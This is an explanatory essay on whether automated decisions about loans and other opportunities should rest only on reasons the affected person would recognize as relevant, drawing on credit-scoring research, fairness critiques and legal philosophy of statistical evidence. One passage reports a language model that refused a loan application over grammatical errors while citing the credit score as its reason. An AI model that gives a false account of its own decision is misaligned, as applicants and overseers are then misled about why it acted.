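# Whether an AI's decisions should rest only on reasons the affected person would recognize as relevant

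## What does it mean to decide about people only on reasons they would recognize as relevant?

Lenders, employers, landlords, insurers and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, what people get. A *consequential decision* grants, denies or changes something important, such as credit, work, housing, insurance or liberty. The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about, who bears its consequences. Much of the debate over such decisions is about whether they are accurate and whether they discriminate. The *recognition requirement* is the further demand that consequential decisions rest only on *recognizable reasons*, which are reasons the decision subject sees, or on reflection could reasonably see, as bearing on the decision. This requirement can conflict with accuracy, because software often predicts better when it uses facts that seem irrelevant.

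In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to an online lender for a loan. The lender gives every applicant points on four factors and lends to anyone whose total is at least 60, but she gets 52.

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants just above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 20 | 21 |
| Debt relative to income | 18 | 19 |
| Time in job | 10 | 9 |
| Type of phone and email address | 4 | 12 |
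| Total | 52 | 61 |

On the first three factors, she scores much like the applicants who were approved. She was refused because of her score for phone and email address. With 12 points there, she would reach 60 and pass, whereas raising her points for repayment record and debts to the others' average would bring her only to 54. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in its *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts this kind of comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing mark as one way to identify the *principal reasons* for a refusal, the few factors that counted most against the applicant.

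Companies have used odder factors than the phone. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, reports that Dutch insurers charged more to customers whose flats had certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A. She also lists signals for judging borrowers, including how fast they scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters when filling out forms.

### Where the four points came from

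The lender could have written its rules by hand. A committee might have decided to refuse anyone with two missed payments in the past year, and a programmer would have turned that policy into software. Agencies that check eligibility for benefits often work this way. Somebody chose each criterion, presumably for a reason, and an applicant can ask what it was. But written rules can also go wrong, because the software can consider only what its designers foresaw. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) describes an assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems on a form used to decide who got a state-provided caregiver.

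The invented lender's developers instead picked an outcome they could measure, say three missed payments within two years. They took the files of past borrowers, whose outcomes they knew, and ran a program that adjusted the weight of every column until the total separated the people who repaid from those who didn't as well as it could. Borrowers with one sort of phone and one sort of email address had defaulted more often, so the column recording this ended up with many points. This could happen without anyone at the lender believing that phones matter, as long as somebody left the column in. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this way of making rules *predictive optimization*, and some critics doubt that good predictions are enough.

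Once the weights are set, the scoring is as rigid as any written rule, so two people with the same four entries get the same total. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the collected rules of US federal agencies, describes a credit scoring system as evaluating creditworthiness "mechanically", based on key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction.

An AI agent offers no such assurance. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task through several steps and takes actions with limited human direction. Many agents run on a language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and takes instructions in ordinary words. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the agent's work as a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, included only systems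 that can operate with minimal human oversight, which in practice meant they could choose their own tools.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether language models discriminate when they decide on loans, uses a core instruction of two sentences. It assigns the model the role of an automated loan underwriting assistant, which must decide whether to approve an application and assign an interest tier from 1 to 5. The instruction includes no points table or list of permitted factors, so anything in the file might affect the decision. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) estimated how much each part of a loan application contributed to several language models' decisions. On US data, the application's ID number influenced most of the models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model received two applications with identical finances. It approved the one in flawless English and refused the one full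 of grammatical errors, giving the credit score as the reason.

The explanation an applicant can get when she asks "why my phone?" depends on the kind of system the lender used. Whoever wrote a rule can defend it or admit that it was silly. The developers of a scoring model can show her the phone's weight and the data behind it, but may have nothing more to offer. A lender that uses an AI agent may not know that the phone counted at all.

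Having a person approve an AI's decision doesn't necessarily help. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that people might follow a computer's recommendation because it seems rational or infallible, or because they want to minimise their own responsibility.

### Four standards for a refusal

The refusal should first of all be accurate. Accuracy is a property of the rule more than of the single case, since even a very good rule will turn away some people who would have repaid. A factor is *statistically relevant* if knowing it improves the prediction. This is an easy test to meet, as an example from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan shows. A coach picks runners by the color of their sneakers. If the fast runners in one group merely happen to like blue, the rule will fail with the next group. But suppose the only shop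 in town sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet are faster. Then sneaker color does predict speed as long as the shop's stock stays the same, although it has no effect on how fast anyone runs.

An accurate prediction can still discriminate. Suppose women in a region default slightly more often than men because employers pay them less, and a lender there subtracts points from every woman's credit score. This makes the lender's forecasts more accurate, but it also treats women worse because of their sex.

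A rule can avoid discrimination and still treat people better or worse on a ground that isn't *morally relevant*, meaning that it isn't a proper reason for doing so in the decision at hand. A death in the family, for example, can cause money trouble, which makes an insurance claim more likely. People of every race and both sexes lose relatives, but many US states still limit how far car insurers may take such events into account. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trace these laws to a belief that people should not suffer for circumstances they weren't responsible for.

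Finally, a reason can be morally relevant even if the person it affects can't see why it matters. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, imagine a hospital whose model for pneumonia patients turns out to depend on skin cancer. They think it would be wrong to dismiss the pattern as an accident of the data, even though not even an expert could explain it. If the pattern is real, it helps show who needs a bed, and medical need is one of the most proper reasons a hospital could have for its decision. Yet if a patient lost the bed to someone with a history of skin cancer, both she and her doctor would be baffled.

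A reason can be recognizable and still fail the other standards. Selbst and Barocas also describe a real pneumonia model that had learned to associate asthma with a *lower* risk of death. Asthma patients in the records had done better because they came to the hospital earlier and got faster treatment. Any patient would agree that asthma matters in pneumonia, but a hospital that used the model to send asthmatics home would be making a dangerous mistake. The reasons people actually recognize can also be morally wrong. A woman brought up to believe that wives shouldn't borrow without their husbands' permission might accept her sex as a good reason for refusing her a loan.

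Suppose for now that the phone factor passes the first two tests: it improves the lender's forecasts, and it is not a *proxy* for race or sex (a factor that stands in for another because the two are correlated). Is it also morally relevant? Whether she can and will repay surely is, but her phone is at best a sign of that. Someone who thinks any reliable sign of repayment is a proper ground for lending will say the phone is morally relevant, because on that view moral relevance is just statistical relevance. Most of the argument over the recognition requirement depends on whether that view is right.

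Wachter proposes that good decision criteria should be stable, transparent, normatively acceptable and "empirically coherent", meaning they have a proven connection, or at least an intuitive link, to the decision. The phone has a proven connection but no intuitive link, so it would count as empirically coherent but might not meet the recognition requirement.

### Three versions of the requirement

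How much the requirement demands depends on what counts as recognition. In the strictest version, a factor may count only if the applicant agrees that it is relevant. This respects her judgment but is close to unworkable. An applicant who has just been refused a loan has a strong motive to deny that the decisive factor matters, while another applicant scored on the same factor might accept it. Agreement also means little if the applicant doesn't know how the score works. Consenting to be scored on a factor is different from agreeing that it is relevant, but *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) raises similar problems for the idea that consent could justify automated decisions. People cannot consent to a system they have never heard of, and their consent is hardly voluntary when every provider in a sector uses one.

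A more moderate version asks whether she *could reasonably* agree, given the facts and an honest effort to think them over, so objections based on annoyance or ignorance no longer count. She might agree if the lender explained that people who buy a good phone outright tend to have savings, and that people who have kept one email address for years tend to lead settled lives. Some factors would still fail. In *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) imagine an electricity company that bases a €1,000 deposit on whether customers drive a particular type of car, live in a particular postal code and were born between 1981 and 1987. It is hard to think of an explanation for using these factors that those customers could reasonably accept.

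The weakness of this version is that plausible explanations are easy to invent. Selbst and Barocas discuss an image model that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. The explanation feels obvious, since wolves live where it snows. But while writing the article, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up. They concluded that the opposite story would have been equally compelling. If people can find a reason for almost any pattern, "could reasonably agree" may rule out very little, and what it does rule out may depend on who is good at inventing explanations.

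The third version applies to the whole scoring rule instead of each factor. The applicant may never understand why her phone matters, so long as the lender could justify the rule to people in her position. It might argue, for example, that without the phone data it would have to turn away hundreds of people with short credit histories, a group she could easily have been in. The political philosopher John Rawls applied this kind of test to a state's constitution, whose essentials must be ones that no reasonable person would reject. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that the test extends to automated decisions. Reasonable people disagree about details such as how many wrongful refusals are worth one avoided default, and they can't settle that disagreement using only the reasons they all share.

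The opposite worry is that this version is too easy to satisfy. If the lender may appeal to the benefits for borrowers in general, any factor that predicts well enough could count as relevant, and the requirement would add little to a demand for accuracy. But the requirement isn't empty, because the lender must justify its refusals to the people it refuses, and it can't do that by citing its own profits.

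### Disclosure and the right to decide

Using relevant reasons is different from disclosing the reasons used. If the lender told the applicant that it refused her because of her type of phone and email address, that would be a *faithful explanation*, one that names the factors that produced the decision and not merely plausible ones. She would know why she was refused and still think it absurd. US law requires lenders to send such a statement, called an *adverse action notice*. According to the CFPB, a lender must disclose an actual reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. A different lender that considered only repayment records and debts, but never told anyone so, would meet a demand for relevance but not one for openness.

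Selbst and Barocas draw the same distinction between two complaints about models. A model is inscrutable when its rules are too numerous and entangled for anyone to follow. It is nonintuitive when people can follow the rules but can't make sense of the relationships behind them. The invented score has only four lines and is easy to add up, so opening it to inspection would not address the applicant's real objection.

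Having good reasons for a decision also doesn't give someone *legitimacy*, the moral standing to make it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who is hopeless with money. You might make better financial choices for this friend than the friend does, and for excellent reasons, but that wouldn't entitle you to make them. Conversely, a lender with every right to decide on loans can still decide one badly. Stone and Mittelstadt class accuracy and fairness as matters of how someone uses power, and the recognition requirement seems to belong in the same class.

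Other writers use "legitimacy" more broadly. For Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, it covers whether it is fair to deploy a system at all, which depends partly on how well the decision-maker can justify its scheme. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) calls plain accuracy "mathematical legitimacy" and uses "social legitimacy" for the rationale for letting a particular model and its features control access to an opportunity. In these broader senses, a bad enough choice of factors could itself make a lender's decisions illegitimate.

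*Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a decision-maker has the standing to decide, and that belief can be wrong. People thought Enron and Volkswagen were upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt, who cite both cases, expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated systems, because the systems look objective, people get used to them, and their workings are often trade secrets. A lender that didn't mention the phone might well be trusted more than one that listed it in the refusal letter, even if both used the same score.

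## Is it enough for a decision to be accurate and free of discrimination?

The invented lender can defend its phone factor without claiming that phones matter. It wants to lend to people who will repay, and the type of phone and email address helps to find them. Without this information it would make more mistakes, which would hurt applicants as well as shareholders. Some applicants who would have repaid would go without a loan, while others would take on a debt they couldn't manage and end up dealing with a debt collector. An applicant who intends to repay should therefore want the most accurate score she can get, however silly parts of it look. She has no complaint left as long as the score doesn't treat people worse because of their race or sex.

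Decision-makers who stick to sensible-looking factors can do worse. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on the rules housing authorities write for allocating assistance. The authorities put veterans ahead of households especially burdened by rent, although helping those households is closer to the program's basic purpose. Being a veteran is a recognizable reason for priority, but it doesn't identify the people who most need help with the rent. To build a model, the authority would at least have to state what it was trying to predict.

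### What a phone and an email address reveal

Evidence that odd factors work comes from a German online furniture shop. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, analyzed 270,399 purchases made there between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop shipped the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each purchase was in effect a short-term loan, averaging about €320. If a customer hadn't paid after three reminders, the shop passed the claim to a debt collector and the researchers counted it as a default.

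For 94 percent of the purchases, the shop also had a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing and payment histories. The researchers compared this score with the customer's "digital footprint", ten facts that the shop picked up for almost nothing when someone used its website. Five were the device type, the operating system, the email provider, the customer's route to the site, and the time of day. The other five were whether the customer had blocked tracking, typed only in lower case, mistyped their email address, had their name in the address, and had a number in it.

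| Purchases by customers with a bureau score | Share that ended in default |
|---|---|
| All | 0.94% |
| Apple mobile operating system | 1.07% |
| Android | 1.79% |
| T-Online email (comes with a paid internet package) | 0.51% |
| Yahoo email (free) | 1.96% |
| Mac computer and T-Online email | 0.36% |
| Android and Yahoo email | 4.30% |
| Typing error in the email address | 5.09% |

A score's AUC (area under the curve) measures how well it separates good risks from bad ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen customer who paid is ranked as a better risk than a randomly chosen customer who defaulted. Guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect score gives 100. The bureau score had an AUC of 68.3 percent, the footprint alone 69.6 percent, and the two together 73.6 percent. The footprint's 1.3-point lead is small, and when Berg and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2020, they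 said only that the footprint matches the bureau score. The improvement from combining the two matters more to the lender's argument, because it means the footprint contains information that the payment history lacks.

Some of that information indicates wealth, since people with expensive devices tend to be richer. But the facts that people can change for free, such as the time of day and the typing, together predicted default better (67.2 percent) than the device and email provider did (61.0 percent). Berg and colleagues suggest that some of these facts reflect character, such as self-control.

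The footprint was also useful for customers whose credit history was too short for a bureau score. Its AUC for them was about 68 percent on purchases the researchers hadn't used to build the model. Before October 2015, the shop had judged some of these customers by the average creditworthiness of the area where they lived, and 11.65 percent of those it accepted defaulted. After it switched to the footprint, it still accepted roughly one in ten of them, and the default rate fell to 6.44 percent. The shop said it could not have kept lending at the old default rate, so the likely alternative for these customers was no credit at all, which anyone who wants to ban the phone factor needs to address.

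For a group made up mostly of purchases above €1,100, the shop already used bureau scores and added only the footprint. Defaults in this group fell from 3.62 to 2.33 percent, while the share of customers the shop accepted rose from 39.0 to 40.1 percent. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have contributed, but Berg and colleagues found a similar drop after allowing for time trends and the kind of purchase. Some people with weak bureau scores and good footprints could now buy on credit, but some with middling bureau scores and poor footprints no longer could. The invented applicant is in much the same position as the people who lost access to credit.

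### The price of leaving the phone out

Suppose the invented lender makes 700 loans a year. Using all four factors, it has 35 defaults, or 5 percent. If it dropped the phone and email factor and lent to the 700 applicants with the best totals on the other three, it would have 42 defaults, or 6 percent. At $5,000 lost per default, the seven extra defaults would cost $35,000, or $50 per loan. The cost per loan is the loss per default multiplied by the rise in the default rate. The one-point rise is invented, but it is a little smaller than the 1.29-point difference at the furniture shop.

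The number of loans stays at 700, so dropping the factor also means that seven fewer people who would have repaid get a loan. They have a grievance too, though they will never find out.

Most people accept costs like this $50 per loan in other cases. The lender in the earlier example made its forecasts more accurate by subtracting points from every woman's score, and banning that practice makes its loans slightly more expensive. At $500 per loan, the argument for keeping the phone as a factor would be much stronger, particularly if the lender passed the cost on to borrowers with little money. The calculation shows that the recognition requirement costs money, and roughly what the amount depends on. It can't show that the requirement achieves nothing worth paying for, as someone who thinks accuracy and non-discrimination are enough must believe.

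### Consistent but arbitrary

The natural complaint about the phone factor is that it's arbitrary. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan take from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman a distinction between two senses of the word. A decision can be arbitrary because the decision-maker is inconsistent, as when one loan officer refuses an application that another would have approved. It can also be arbitrary because the rule behind it has no good reason. The coach who picks runners by the color of their sneakers might never make an exception, but his choices would still be arbitrary in the second sense.

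The lender's score is consistent. It also appears to use the phone for a good reason, since the phone helps predict defaults and the lender wants to avoid them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat this as a real attraction of predictive optimization, because neither written policies nor loan officers' habits guarantee that their criteria serve a purpose. But this reasoning holds only if the target, the outcome the model predicts, is a good stand-in for the decision-maker's goal.

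Their main example is a healthcare system that used a model to choose patients for a program of extra care. The developers had trained the model to predict healthcare costs. Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races, partly because they received less care, so the model underestimated how much they would benefit from the program. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan suggest that the healthcare system may really have wanted to cut costs. If so, the target suited the goal and the problem was the goal itself, although people usually blame the choice of target.

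The invented lender's target, three missed payments within two years, has similar weaknesses. It counts a borrower who misses three payments during an illness but later repays everything as a failure, and one who skips meals to pay on time as a success. The lender could also aim for profit and train the model to predict income from interest and late fees. The new score might favor people who often pay late but never default. It could be very accurate and free of discrimination, yet applicants would have good reason to object to it. A demand for accuracy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the model should predict, and the data can't determine that.

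It is also unclear how accurate a score must be. Even the combined score at the furniture shop would rank about one in four pairs of customers in the wrong order. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report that models in use typically have AUCs of 70 to 80 percent. They point out that a family wrongly separated because of a child-protection model gets little comfort from hearing that no better prediction was available. They don't offer a threshold, and it's hard to see how a single one could suit both a furniture shop and a child-protection agency.

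### Must a factor cause the outcome?

A rule can rest on a coincidence in the data, as the coach's does when the fast runners merely happen to like blue. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting, and their standard test for it is to try the rule on cases they held back when building it. Berg and colleagues ran tests of this kind and found that the link between phones and defaults was not a coincidence. They split the customers into random halves, built the model on one half and tested it on the other, and repeated this 100 times. The AUC dropped by less than one point. A model built on the first five months of data also did about as well on the last five.

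The sneaker story is harder to deal with if the town's only shop sells each size in its own color. Testing the rule on held-back data won't reveal any problem, because all the data come from a town with one shop, and the rule fails only when a second shop opens. Email addresses might work the same way. In Germany, a T-Online address predicted reliable payment, and customers could get one only by buying an internet package from a fairly expensive provider. If the provider started giving addresses away, the link could disappear, and the lender might not notice until borrowers defaulted.

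One response, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe without simply endorsing it, is that decision-makers have a duty to use only factors that cause the outcome. This would rule out both sneaker colors and phones, and it seems to match what people mean when they say a factor has nothing to do with the decision.

Taken literally, though, the proposal to consider only causes excludes too much. Late payments last year mostly don't cause late payments next year. Both come from something else, such as an unsteady income or a habit of losing bills. The repayment record is a symptom, yet almost everyone would expect a lender to look at it. School grades are symptoms too, and doctors would have a hard time diagnosing pneumonia if they couldn't consider symptoms such as a cough.

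A defender could relax the rule and allow any factor that shares a cause with the outcome. The repayment record would then be acceptable, because an unsteady income explains both the old missed payments and the new ones. But a low income can also explain both a cheap phone and a default, and foot size explains both the color of the sneakers and the speed of the runner. Most correlations that aren't coincidences have some explanation of this kind. The relaxed rule would allow nearly all of them, so it would add very little to the requirement that a factor predict reliably.

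The proposal also excludes too little, because a factor can cause default without being morally relevant. A death in the family can cause missed payments, but it is a doubtful ground for refusing someone a loan. Low pay due to an employer's prejudice can also cause default. So can a high interest rate, which means a lender could make a borrower default by charging her more and then cite the default as proof that she was a bad risk.

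The causal requirement does capture a point about reliability. Someone who knows why a factor predicts an outcome has a better idea of when it will stop doing so. This is a good reason for lenders to investigate why the phone is predictive before they rely on it, but anyone who cares only about accuracy can accept that reason.

### Factors that stop working when people know about them

The applicant learns from her refusal letter that she was denied the loan because of her phone and email address. She could borrow her sister's phone, open a paid email account and apply again, which would raise her score without changing her chance of repaying. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this gaming, meaning that people change a factor to get a different decision without changing the outcome the factor is supposed to predict.

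What happens next depends on how hard it is to imitate a reliable borrower. If anyone can do it easily, everyone does, and the factor no longer separates good risks from bad. If copying is expensive or tedious, the factor may remain useful and could even become more informative, because only some people will bother. Berg and colleagues think most of the footprint's predictive power comes from facts that are costly to fake or that require attention at every purchase. Their data showed no sign of gaming but covered little more than a year.

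Even where gaming is difficult, people may try. Berg and colleagues compare the footprint to the expensive suit that people once wore to visit the bank. The suit was needed only for the visit, but to keep up a good footprint, a person would have to own an expensive device, pay for email, avoid shopping at night, never click on an advertisement and type carefully. None of this makes anyone better at managing money, and buying the device might make it harder to repay the loan. Someone who wants a better repayment record, by contrast, has to pay her bills on time, which is what the lender wants.

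A lender that relies on the phone therefore has much more reason to hide its criteria than one that relies on the repayment record. This gives the recognition requirement some support. Applicants can often act on the reasons they recognize in ways that make them better risks, so publishing those reasons does little harm and may do some good.

But factors that people recognize as relevant can still reward the wrong behavior. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) discusses a proposal to allocate donated kidneys partly by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Most patients could see the sense in that. Yet patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, so the proposal would have weakened patients' incentive to look after the kidneys they had. And some factors that people wouldn't recognize as relevant,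 such as the time of day when someone applied for an earlier loan, are impossible to change after the fact.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues, who include Barocas and Narayanan, go beyond objecting to particular factors and argue that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default whenever it governs important decisions about individuals. They think developers should have to show that it is legitimate before they use it. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications, and examined eight closely. The eight included a pretrial risk score, a hiring platform, a tool for screening families for child abuse, and Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. They looked for seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of all seven in every case.

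Several of the flaws apply to the invented lender. It learns about defaults only from people who got loans. If it turns away everyone with a cheap phone and a free email address, it will never learn how many of them would have repaid, and its decisions will still look accurate in its records. Its decisions can also change the outcomes they are supposed to predict. If the model rates a borrower as risky, the lender may charge her more interest, and the higher payments make her more likely to default. A company's own claims about accuracy can also be badly wrong. Epic, a healthcare technology company, reported an AUC of between 76 and 83 percent for its sepsis detection model, but researchers who tested it in 2021 found 63 percent.

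Wang and colleagues also invent a state, West Dakota, that abolishes its minimum driving age. Anyone who passes a driving test can get a license if a model predicts a low risk of accidents. The state expects to license 10 percent more teenagers while reducing teenage accidents by 15 percent. But wealth and neighborhood turn out to be strong predictors, families move to get better scores, and the accident figures are worse than expected. Parents can't plan when to buy a car, and teenagers who are denied a license can't find out why.

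Almost everything that could fail in the story does, so it is more useful with most of the failures removed. Suppose the model did cut accidents by 15 percent, year after year, and favored no race or class. Many people would probably still prefer the age limit. A minimum age of 16 is a crude rule that keeps some careful 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless 17-year-olds onto it. But everyone knows the rule in advance, can see roughly why it exists, and will eventually meet it by waiting. If these are good reasons to accept more accidents, then accuracy and non-discrimination are not enough; otherwise, the preference for the age limit may just be habit.

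Wang and colleagues' argument is a weaker answer to this question than it looks, because most of the seven flaws they describe are ways in which a system is less accurate, less fair or less efficient than its developers promised. They say that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". Somebody who believes that accuracy and non-discrimination are enough can agree with nearly all of this and conclude that many current systems should be abandoned because they don't meet that standard. The main exception is the complaint that people can't contest the decisions. In the Netherlands, an algorithm wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often on the basis of incorrect data, and they had no effective way to object. Yet even this complaint is partly about accuracy, since appeals are a way to catch errors.

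Stone and Mittelstadt object that Wang and colleagues confuse legitimacy with accuracy and fairness. A bank that lends under ordinary banking law may already be entitled to decide who gets a loan, even if its model is poor. This seems right about what "legitimacy" means, but it doesn't answer the applicant's complaint, which is about the decision rather than the lender's right to make it.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, criticizes the other half of the standard, the focus on discrimination. Some employers assess applicants by having them play a game where they decide how long to wait before popping a balloon on a screen. Others have software rate applicants' recorded videos. When journalists tested one video tool, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the candidate's score considerably. Narayanan thinks a tool like this would demean applicants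 even if it treated men and women of every race alike, because their chance of a job would depend on performing for a machine and guessing which tricks raise their score. He adds that employers rarely use such tests to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build them.

These tools probably don't predict job performance either, so requiring accuracy would already rule them out. A balloon game that did pick out good call-center workers would be a harder case. Some of Narayanan's complaint would disappear, because the employer would no longer be making people perform for nothing. But an applicant rejected because of the game might still feel that nobody had taken her seriously, and we can't tell from the game's accuracy or from statistics about groups whether that feeling points to a real wrong.

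### Does a private lender owe anyone good reasons?

Some philosophers would say that deciding for irrelevant reasons does not in itself wrong the person affected. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *On the Ground of Her Sex(uality)* (1998), argued that people have no general duty to be rational, so being irrational does not in itself wrong anyone. Matt Cavanagh, in *Against Equality of Opportunity* (2002), denied that employers owe jobs to the best candidates. He argued that people have a claim not to be treated with unwarranted contempt, which explains much of what is wrong with racism, but no claim to be judged on merit.

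This view is more plausible than it may sound. People choose friends, tenants and plumbers for all sorts of poor reasons, and the people they pass over usually can't say that anyone has wronged them. The lender's money is its own. If it refuses good borrowers because of their phones, it loses their business, and a competitor can lend to them instead. The applicant wasn't entitled to the loan, so it's unclear how she could be entitled to good reasons for being refused. The law generally holds governments to a stricter standard than private companies.

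The no-duty view also undermines the claim that accuracy is morally required. If the lender doesn't owe the applicant good reasons, it doesn't owe her an accurate score either, and could decide by tossing a coin. People who think decisions must be both accurate and non-discriminatory can't rely on Gardner and Cavanagh, because on their view avoiding discrimination would be enough.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply that important decisions are different. In their view, most people would object to an employer or lender who decided by tossing coins because doing so shows a lack of respect for the people whose lives it affects. This reaction is common, but Gardner or Cavanagh could ask why it is correct. A coin toss is sometimes the fairest method available, for example when there are more equally good applicants than places.

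Creel and Hellman concede more to the no-duty view. They think a single lender with a foolish rule generally does not wrong the people it turns away. They point out that a borrower who complains that a lender's score is badly designed is in effect saying the lender has a duty to her to pursue its own interests better, which would be an odd duty to owe someone else. They allow for exceptions. A lender might wrong applicants by considering their phones, for example, if it had announced that it looked only at income and repayment and they had spent time applying because of that.

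Creel and Hellman think the moral problem starts when the same rule operates everywhere. If one lender counts a cheap phone against an applicant, that is a nuisance, because she can go to another. But if most lenders buy the same score, or train different scores on the same data, they will all refuse her. She may then be unable to borrow at all, and shutting her out of a whole area of life needs a justification that refusing her one loan did not. There is no such justification for a rule that doesn't even serve the lenders' own ends. Accuracy provides some justification, but Creel and Hellman doubt that it is always enough when the exclusion is severe.

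This answers the claim that competition will protect the applicant, because competition helps only if lenders make different mistakes. It gives only limited support to the recognition requirement. A bad repayment record can also shut a person out of every bank in the country, and she would understand why. Creel and Hellman's objection applies to her too, since it concerns how many lenders refuse her, whatever their reasons.

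Creel and Hellman's remedy makes the difference clearer. Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Creel and Hellman suggest choosing among such models at random for each decision, so that the same people don't lose out every time. The invented applicant would then have a real chance of a loan somewhere. But if she asked why a particular lender had refused her, part of the honest answer would be that the computer had randomly picked a model that counted phones.

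## Is it wrong to judge one person by statistics about others?

The applicant can also object that the lender's evidence is about other people. The lender refused her because others with phones and email addresses like hers had defaulted more often. This is a *statistical judgment*, a judgment about one person based on how often something is true of people who share some of that person's features. Courts are reluctant to hold people liable on such grounds, even when the numbers meet the official standard of proof. Philosophers have offered several explanations for this reluctance. If one of them also applies to loans, the applicant has a complaint even if the lender's method is accurate and doesn't discriminate.

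### The rodeo and the bus

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 had paid. The management picks one person at random and sues for the price of admission. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence to get in. In a civil case, the person suing normally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than false. Since 501 of the 1,000 didn't pay, the chance that this person didn't is 50.1 percent, so by that standard the management should win. It could also win against each of the other 999 people and collect 1,499 admissions for 1,000 seats. But ruling against even one person on this evidence seems wrong.

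A similar real case began in 1941, when a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a woman to drive into a parked car and didn't stop. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company ran a line on that street, so it presumably ran most of the buses there. She sued the company and lost. According to Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the judge conceded that the "mathematical chances" might somewhat favor her but held that this wasn't enough.

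Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two versions of an invented case in which a bus causes harm. In one, nobody sees the bus, but the Blue Bus Company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. In the other, a witness who is right 70 percent of the time says the bus was one of Blue Bus's. The risk of error is the same in both, yet a court would normally accept the witness's testimony and reject the ownership figure.

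Higher percentages don't remove the problem. Smith describes a riot in which 100 people carry televisions out of a shop and only one has paid. The police stop Joe, who is carrying one of the televisions, and know nothing else about him. He is 99 percent likely to be a thief, but Smith thinks convicting him would seriously wrong him.

### Is a causal link missing?

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suspects that statistical evidence strikes people as inadequate because it lacks a causal connection with what it is supposed to prove. In her version of the case, a cab causes an accident in a town where six out of ten cabs are red. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why he says so. The evidence could also be a cause of the accident, for example if the red cab company had just given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl.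 Or the evidence and the accident could share a cause. If a red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on and its driver was drunk, his drunkenness would explain both crashes. The share of red cabs in town has none of these connections with the accident. The other examples supply *individualized evidence*, which is held to be connected with the particular person or event, and not only with a class the person or event belongs to.

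Thomson defends individualized evidence without claiming that it is more reliable. In her example, a man holds five of 100 lottery tickets, so he will probably lose, but you don't know that he will. If you told him you knew he would lose and he threw his tickets away, you would have treated him badly even if all five turned out to be losers, because you would have been right only by luck. A jury's verdict causes someone to suffer a penalty, so Thomson thinks the jurors should likewise have more than good odds. They should have reason to think that some fact guarantees the defendant's guilt, as the real color of a cab might guarantee what a witness saw.

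Thomson's test fits the rodeo and the bus, but it is harder to apply to the loan. A default that hasn't happened can't have caused anything in the applicant's file. The phone and a future default could share a cause, such as a low income, but the lender doesn't know whether she has this phone because she is poor, because it was a present, or because she doesn't care about phones. A missed payment last year seems more closely connected with a missed payment next year, at least if it came from carelessness, though one missed during a stay in hospital might be unrelated. The test therefore favors the repayment record over the phone, but only by degree, and neither guarantees what she will do.

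### Would the evidence have been different?

Enoch and colleagues propose another test, sensitivity. Evidence for a claim is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70 percent of the buses. They find the same contrast in lotteries. A person can know that a ticket has lost from reading the result in a newspaper but not from the odds alone, even if both have the same one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

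The rodeo is an awkward case for this test. Suppose the man the management sued was one of the 501 who didn't pay. If he had paid, 500 of the 1,000 would have done so, the chance that he hadn't would have been exactly 50 percent, and the management would have lost. If he had stayed at home, it couldn't have sued him. The evidence against him is therefore sensitive, but it doesn't seem any fairer. Smith makes a similar point about Joe, who might have walked past the shop empty-handed if he hadn't stolen anything. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, uses this kind of case against Thomson, because the statistics depend causally on what each person did.

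Smith also describes a witness who truthfully reports that a bus was blue but would have lied to blame the company if it had been another color. Her evidence isn't sensitive, but a court that didn't know about her grudge could reasonably accept it. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre maintain that their account can deal with counterexamples.

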